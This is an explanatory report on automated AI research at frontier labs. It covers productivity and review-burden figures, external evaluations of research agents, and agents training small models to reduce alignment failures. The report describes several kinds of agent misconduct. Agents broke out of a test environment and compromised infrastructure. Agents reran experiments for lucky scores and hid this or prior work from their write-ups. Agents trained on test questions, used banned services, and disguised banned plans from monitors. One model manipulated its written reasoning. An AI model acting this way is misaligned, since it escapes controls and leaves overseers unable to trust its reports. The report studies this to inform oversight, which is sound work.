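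OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figure shows how much people still direct the system in practice, but not how well they understand its work, since an intervention might correct the whole approach or just supply the name of a missing file.

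### Code and review at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure also covers scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share, because Anthropic can't always trace who wrote a line and ordinary software generated some of the rest.

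In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Staff don't all agree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

Kwa (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what eight times the code implies for research. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output if each line is as good and as concise as before. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. For example, if research output grew with the square root of the amount of code when nothing else changed, eight times the code would produce about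 2.8 times the research. The gain would be smaller if agents wrote longer code to do the same thing.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

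The eightfold rise is better evidence of the review workload than of research progress, because someone has to check the code whether or not it advances research. Anthropic explains its review bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Suppose an engineer used to spend one hour a day reviewing code. Reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take eight hours, a full working day. The company could slow down, have engineers read less carefully, or hand part of the reading to a model. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

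Anthropic's automated reviewer already does some of this reading, but in the company's test on past claude.ai incidents, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs. If the number of bugs rose eightfold, in line with the amount of code, removing a third of them would still leave more than five times as many as before. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the bugs in the test had already got past skilled engineers, and the reviewer may catch a larger share of ordinary ones.

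But the test covered only bugs that caused incidents on a website, where a failure is usually obvious. A bug in a scoring script may cause no incident. If the script gives slightly too much credit to long answers, training finishes normally and the model becomes wordier. Nobody would record that bug as an incident, so a test based on past incidents can't show whether the reviewer would catch it.

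In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three broader measurements: how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Scribner (2026) reports in the Axios article *What "RSI" means* that AI was leading about 26% of Anthropic's research and development and collaborating on 90%. Scribner also describes critics who see this as a sign of automated coding more than of approaching self-improvement.

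The 26% is consistent with the 80% for code, because an engineer can lead a project in which Claude writes all the code. It is also more relevant to oversight, but it depends heavily on how the company divides up work and how it distinguishes leading from helping. If an agent runs forty small tests for a project that a person planned, counting each test separately would give a much higher share than counting the project once.

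### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's models do best when someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. In one regular test, Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make it run faster without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not apply to real training runs.

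Research also requires decisions that no program can score, such as whether to rerun a failed experiment or look for a fault in the data. Anthropic tested models on such decisions using records of researchers' Claude Code sessions on open-ended problems from January to March 2026. The team picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before correcting course. It showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

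Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. The 64% figure is based on 129 moments, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points.

Anthropic chose moments where the researchers had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. The 64% therefore does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. To check whether the judge simply favoured Claude, the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. This makes a strong general bias unlikely, though the judge could still favour Claude when two suggestions are close in quality.

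The two results can be combined. Suppose that a share q of all research decisions are poor ones and that the test moments are typical of their kind. The model would then win

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time. This exceeds one half only if q is above about 68%, so the researchers would have to choose badly in more than two thirds of cases before the model was the better guide overall. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, but someone would have to recognise when the researcher was wrong and the model was right.

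The comparison is most useful for measuring each new model against the last, which is how Anthropic uses it. A rising score would suggest that people could soon hand more of these decisions to models. It would not show whether the decisions kept unwanted traits out of a model, because the judge assessed how well each step would advance the investigation. Anthropic has also had agents run a whole project on an alignment problem, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

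### The training pause in July 2026

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. (Containers are isolated software environments for running programs.) OpenAI later restored the service with significant new restrictions, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

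OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It presents the pause as a response to the incident in which its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring. Some work resumed under tighter controls while other work stayed paused. From July 20 to August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models, then the newest, went to testing the safety and security changes.

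On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, as defined in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI then restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

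Researchers had moved much of their work to other models. A restriction on one model can therefore make that model safer to work on without reducing the total amount of research people have to review. To let human review catch up, the company would also have to limit how it uses the freed computing power.

The pause supports the objection that people supervise each generation and can step in when something goes wrong. OpenAI stopped valuable training on its newest models and, by its own account, now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But a slow change in a model's habits, unlike a security breach, is not a single event that someone can discover on a particular day. The goblin habit grew over several releases without anyone stopping a training run.

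The breach also affects how far a developer can trust its own records, because a training run's logs and scores are evidence only if nothing has interfered with the systems that produce them. OpenAI already has reason to doubt one kind of record, its models' written reasoning. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this reasoning as evidence of the models' intentions is "progressively diminishing". Kahn reports that GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning and that models can now complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence developers have in monitoring.

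### From activity to progress

The companies' usage figures don't measure how much faster their models are improving, so capability measurements are a better guide. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gave the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a month after Pachocki published OpenAI's. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, regardless of how many agents or lines of code went into building the model. A lower loss is better, and it falls over time at both companies.

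Pretraining loss is much less useful for detecting drift because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models built on the same base would have the same pretraining loss even if one later learned to flatter users or mention goblins.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

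Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the true rate had doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

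Doubling is a much smaller increase than eight times the code, though the two figures use different starting periods. It is still enough to strain oversight, because if a model's abilities now change as much in one year as they used to in two, people have half as long to examine each step.

The check still left readers dependent on Anthropic. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers can't examine much of the evidence behind them.

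Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which might give it a reason to make its progress look impressive. However, after comparing the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR said that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

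METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

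## Outside tests of agents as researchers

METR formed its view of what AI can do in training by examining one company from the inside. Other researchers have given agents a research task and a budget, then checked the work themselves. The agents handled most of the engineering but invented very little. These tests are also useful for judging oversight, because the researchers could compare what an agent reported with what it had done.

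### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, measures whether agents can find something as good as a training method that people invented recently and the agents have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives early results for one such method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* describes SDPO, which trains a model on lessons from its own earlier mistakes.

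OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that train models, and no internet access. Each agent had to think of ideas, write the code, run the training and analyse the results, and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI compared the agent's method with a strong existing method, the baseline, and worked out how much of SDPO's improvement it had matched:

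share = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

For example, if the baseline got 50 points and SDPO got 60, an agent whose method got 51.5 would have a share of 15%.

Sol's share was 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the baseline could have been trained further in the same time. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, and counted only the parts of the method that fell within the task, the share was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed it did.

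By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better, but none matched SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the agents struggled both to come up with the idea and to make it work once they knew it.

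### What the write-ups left out

When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention its reruns.

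Luck alone can produce a result that looks respectable. In the example where SDPO adds ten points, suppose that repeated runs of the baseline vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs would, on average, score about 1.2 points above the baseline's true average. An agent that reported only its best run could then claim about 12% of SDPO's gain for a method that does nothing.

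Both agents also made their methods sound newer than they were. They described in detail how the methods worked, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that their own reasoning showed they had started from. Astra's more important omission was SDPO, which it never mentioned in its write-up although it had searched the starting code for that name. A manager who read only the write-up might conclude that AI had independently invented a strong training method, when Astra had most likely remembered one.

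Owen and Bye say the original write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and they can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, people had to check every result, which removes part of the benefit of delegating the work. METR had a similar problem in June 2026, when its measurement of Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

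### Two unpublished research questions

InnovationEval gives agents a number to improve, but a lot of research has no such number. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found two research teams that had each written a conference paper that was not yet public. The evaluators gave each paper's main question to an agent, and one of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The evaluators call this a shadow evaluation.

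One question was about the personas a language model can take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that predicts from tables has changed in kind. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

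Both papers still scored low enough for a clear rejection. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the paper on tables got 1.

On the tables question, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly by testing them on artificial changes to the data. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent with the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its reviewer, David Africa, thought the main traits it tested looked hand-picked, and found the writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

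Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, so a larger one would probably not have helped much. Africa did find one result potentially interesting: training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One of these, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. A more lenient outside tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

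The AI reviewers found real faults, which is partly encouraging for automated review, but they listed the serious faults among many minor ones. Because both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether these reviewers can tell good research from bad or would reject almost anything.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every error.

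The team repeated the tables experiment with Sol, which spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to answer the question. But Sol wrote down its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result, whereas in InnovationEval the same model looked for runs that scored well by chance. One possible reason is that InnovationEval rewarded a higher number, while a paper can report that nothing worked. If so, a developer can't assume that an agent that reports honestly on one kind of project will do so on another.

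### Training small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a job much closer to everyday work at an AI company. An agent gets a small base model and one GPU for ten hours, and must raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It has no starter code or training data, but it can search the web. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks, covering maths, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

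The main score is a weighted average over the benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

where the official model is the version that the original developer trained as an assistant. With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes equals the simple average of the shares it closes on each benchmark.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official models. The agent therefore closed about 36% of the gap between the base and official models. It closed 89% of the gap on tool use but only 9% on creative writing.

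Even these shares can overstate how much a model has learned. On the science benchmark, the agent closed about 61% of the gap, but most of that improvement could have come from learning the answer format. The base models scored 8.5%, largely because they often failed to answer in the required format. The agent's models scored 25.5%, and guessing would get 25% because the questions are multiple choice. When Rank's team showed the base models some example questions and answers, without any training, their overall score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%.

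Agents beat the official models on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, the agent was optimizing for a single benchmark, while Google was training a general assistant.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, later gave agents a set of tools and rules based on how experienced engineers organise training. GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with these, up from 23.2% without them. This apparent gain of 3.7 points warrants some caution, because Rank's team had measured the same model without the tools at 20.2%, on different hardware, which is 3.0 points below the *AutoTrainess* starting figure.

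| Who trained the small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1% |
| Nobody, but with examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with Yu and colleagues' tools | 26.9% |
| The original developers | 51.1% |

The rules banned training on the test questions and submitting a different model. A judge model looked for violations, and any run it flagged got the untrained model's score. In one set of newly tested agents, it raised 23 flags against five agents for training on test material. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, while others copied them into data they described as synthetic. One agent, after repeated failures, submitted a ready-made assistant instead of the model it was supposed to train. Another used a paid service that its instructions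 prohibited. It had acknowledged the ban hours earlier, but the instruction had probably dropped out of the text it could see.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so these results are weak evidence of a general rule. The judge could also have missed violations or flagged runs that had none.

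### Honest reports that mislead

Some of the rule-breaking may have been accidental. The tool-use benchmark has a public dataset with a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this and trained on them. An agent that made this mistake could truthfully report that it had trained on the "train" data and scored 90% on the test. A reader would think the model had learned to use tools, when it had been trained on the test questions.

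The paper on tables was misleading in another way. Its individual results may all have been correct, but they came from too few tests to support the conclusion. Checks for drift carry the same risk, because people usually hope to find nothing. Suppose an agent tests the phone company's support model with forty one-message complaints and reports that it found no false promises. The report would be true even if the model makes false promises in longer conversations, and the developer would have to look at the test messages to see that longer conversations weren't tested.

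A researcher who reads only an agent's report can be wrong about what a run produced, even when the agent hid nothing. Asking agents to be honest does not solve this, because an agent can't report a fault it hasn't noticed.

Reading everything the agent did is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say that the team behind the shadow evaluations spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The two main runs lasted a total of 288 hours, so even if the team read only the logs from those runs, it spent about an hour on every three hours of agent time. At that rate, the 25 hours of agent time that OpenAI uses for each person's workday would take more than eight hours to read. Ordinary review would not need to be as thorough, but it would have to be much faster to keep up.

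Better records would help a reviewer choose what to read. Yu and colleagues' system requires the agent to log each round of training, including the data, method and starting checkpoint, and to save 15 randomly chosen test examples with the model's answers and scores. On one of the base models, removing the tools for logging and planning lowered the average score from 32.6% to 24.1%, so the record-keeping seems to help the agent as well. A reviewer could read the 15 examples in a few minutes and might notice answers in the wrong format, but would be less likely to notice that the model had trained on the test questions, because its answers would look good.

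### Few tasks and fast-rising scores

InnovationEval has so far used one human method, and the shadow evaluations used two papers, so different choices could have given quite different results. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers who ran the study were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They disclose this, and they released the reviews and much of the other material so that others could check their judgement.

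Technical limits may also have held the agents back. A bug in the agent software forced 14 restarts in one shadow evaluation and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there may be weak evidence of what Anthropic's own staff can do with the model.

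Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a newer test with more tasks, similarly reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine learning research challenges. The agents had twelve hours and powerful GPUs, and they could design their own experiments and measurements.

These results aren't strong evidence about what agents will be able to do in a year. On PostTrainBench, the best Claude score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months of model releases. Rank and colleagues think that reaching about 30% will be relatively easy, because it mostly requires teaching the base models to follow instructions and use the right format. They expect closing the rest of the gap to be harder, since it probably requires distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. Every agent they tested relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning.

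Epoch AI can't keep using SDPO to measure invention, because new models' training data already includes it. Each new version of the test needs a human method too recent to be in the tested models' training data. Shadow evaluations avoid this problem by using unpublished papers, but they need researchers willing to share their questions and spend days judging an agent's answer.

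## Agents that train other models to behave better

Agents have so far been poor at inventing training methods, but they are good at raising a score that a program can compute. In 2026 Anthropic published two projects that applied this ability to problems in alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. These projects are the strongest evidence yet that automating AI research could reduce misalignment as well as spread it.

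### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April project mentioned earlier, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents did the rest. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise models that are better at the work than they are.

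In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The teacher judged which of two chat answers was better, and the student learned from those imperfect judgements. The team measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, where 0% meant it did no better than its teacher and 100% meant it did as well as when it trained on correct answers.

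Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The agents thought of their own methods, ran the experiments, and shared results and code with each other. The team gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers had.

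The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked and see their score each time. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one answer, submitting again, and checking whether the score went up. In a task about judging whether programs were correct, one agent ran the programs instead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team caught such entries and disqualified them. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and each time they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones.

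Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The best method from the chat task recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, after the team adjusted the method's settings but not its design. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths and made coding performance worse.

The team also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and gained half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The method compares the teacher's labels with the student's own preferences to correct the teacher's mistakes, but on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to correct much. A single attempt with one method is weak evidence, but the result fits the researchers' observation elsewhere that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

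### Ten failures to fix

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more direct task, which was to train a model to misbehave less. They chose ten failures that already had public tests:

- deception, sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- social bias and privacy violations
- power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
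- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals
- obeying prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the model is processing

For each failure, the team picked a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published research, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

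1. The agent reads the survey, its own notes and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes a short paper about its first choice, along with the training code.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code against the rules.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program tests the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others.

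The rules banned using test questions, and they also banned training data written by the agent or by a larger model. The agent could still use public datasets, templates and the small model's own answers. The ban on model-written data ensured that any improvement came from the method and not from copying a better model. It also limited one way an agent's unwanted traits could pass to the model it was training.

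Google's Gemma-2-2B can name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but if a user asks it to continue a document that says the capital is Sydney, it may go along with the claim. The best method an agent found for reducing this kind of deception was to train the model on pairs of examples that were identical except that a planted statement was true in one and false in the other. The model learned to correct the false statements and continue from the true ones. Training on false statements alone might have taught it to contradict everything.

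Many of the other methods used self-distillation, which turned safe models unsafe in Abdel Sadek's experiments, though a frozen teacher did no harm. Chen's team got a compatible result in one comparison on sycophancy. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score, and agents that could also use self-distillation with a frozen teacher closed 18.7%.

### How the agents' methods were scored

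Each failure had between three and five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator worked out c, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the new method had closed. It then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. A method that leaves any benchmark no better scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one symptom and ignoring the rest.

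When Chen's team scored one group of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the team had not used for scoring, it closed 2% and −12%, meaning the model got worse on the second. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, some methods got high scores by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.

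The team also checked whether each method damaged the model's other abilities, using short tests of general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

### What improved and what got worse

The overall score rose on all ten failures, but by very different amounts. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception and 26% for sycophancy.

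Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The top method improved on the untrained model's score on all ten of these benchmarks. The improvement carried over when the team applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The last test was a behavioural audit using Petri, an automated tool in which one model puts another through invented situations and a judge model grades the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure. The grade for prompt injection improved from 8.7 to 2.1. The grade for deception improved only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to the best possible grade, although the same training had closed most of the gap on the deception benchmarks. Evidently, a model that has nearly solved those benchmarks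 can still deceive people quite often in a longer conversation.

On both of these failures, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. One possible explanation is that, past some point, higher benchmark scores no longer reflect improvements the audit can detect. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to be sure.

The fixes reduced other abilities more than the company's publicity suggests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes them as improving behaviour "without degrading capabilities". But the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the test was too small to reject a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. One such drop could be chance, but chance alone would produce ten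 out of ten only about one time in a thousand if the cases were independent (they aren't quite, because they share the same test questions). The phone company's developer could use such a method to stop false promises about refunds and end up with a model that more often ignores a request to keep its answer under a hundred words.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, Chen's team recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team coded each idea and tested it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

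The agents had a large advantage over the people because they saw their scores after every attempt and could try again, which the people could not do. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero. Because the score is a geometric mean, a good idea can get zero overall by scoring zero on a single benchmark. An agent in that position would have seen which benchmark was lowering its score and changed the method.

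The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which favours lucky scores just as reporting only the best of several runs does. This can't explain the gains on the held-out benchmarks, because the agents never saw those scores, but it does inflate the lead over the human ideas. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

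Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. They did about equally well in 30 runs that began with one researcher's proposal and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference, because within about 20 methods they were all working on much the same thing. In April, varied starting points had helped a lot. The change may be partly due to a shared survey of past research, which gave every agent in the August study a stock of human ideas to begin with.

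*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents doing another kind of research, creating benchmarks, and found that people remained pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with the August study, where people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the scoring formula before any agent started work.

### A trial on an early Claude model

All of these models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, so Chen's team also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had been through some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could change only the training data, and it had to reduce all ten failures together without making any significantly worse.

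In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the checkpoint's score in the Petri audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, scored 72%. For comparison, the published training of an open model called Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

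This result is promising and the closest to what a company would actually do, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the usual training. Anthropic's full training has to cover far more than ten failures. The audit was also no longer an independent check, because the agent used it to choose between its attempts. Some of the 65% could therefore be specific to this audit. In the main experiments, the agents worked on benchmarks, and the audit was used only afterwards as a test.

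### Papers written before the results

Research agents in Epoch AI's test had left repeated runs out of their write-ups and exaggerated how new a method was. Chen's team tried to prevent this by having each agent write its paper before training began. The paper explains the method, why it might work, which earlier research it builds on, and how the agent will make the data. The software then freezes the text and shows it beside the result, so the agent can't invent a reason for a lucky score after seeing it.

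A second monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ materially or if the paper omits something needed to reproduce the work. Approval applies only to the exact code that was checked, so any edit requires another check. The agents don't have permission to read the held-out data, which is stored under a separate user account.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. At twenty minutes per paper, a person would need about 530 hours, or thirteen working weeks, to read all the papers, but could read those for the ten winning methods in an afternoon. Because the papers are frozen, anyone investigating a later fault can still check the unread ones to see what the agents tried.

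After the runs, another monitor searched the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor (some attempts did both). One agent planned to defend its data "as a generic pressure pattern". Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The team did not use any of the flagged attempts as a final result.

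The true rate of cheating is probably somewhat higher, since 2.4% counts only what the monitor caught. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final reviewer of suspicious cases all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so an argument that convinced the agent might well have convinced the monitor too. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that current agents are not good enough at finding where cheating occurred in a piece of research. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

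### Errors that reviewers would miss

Three months before the August study, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that the larger plan of handing alignment research to agents could fail even if the agents never cheated on purpose. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that uses each generation of agents to judge whether the next is safe. At some point the research could look convincing but contain a serious mistake that nobody has noticed, leading the developer to release a dangerous model.

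The argument by Bowkis and colleagues depends on distinguishing tasks with clear answers, such as proving a theorem, from tasks with no clear criteria. On some tasks of the second kind, human judgement is also wrong in consistent ways. One example is deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that agents' mistakes on such tasks would be harder to find than people's.

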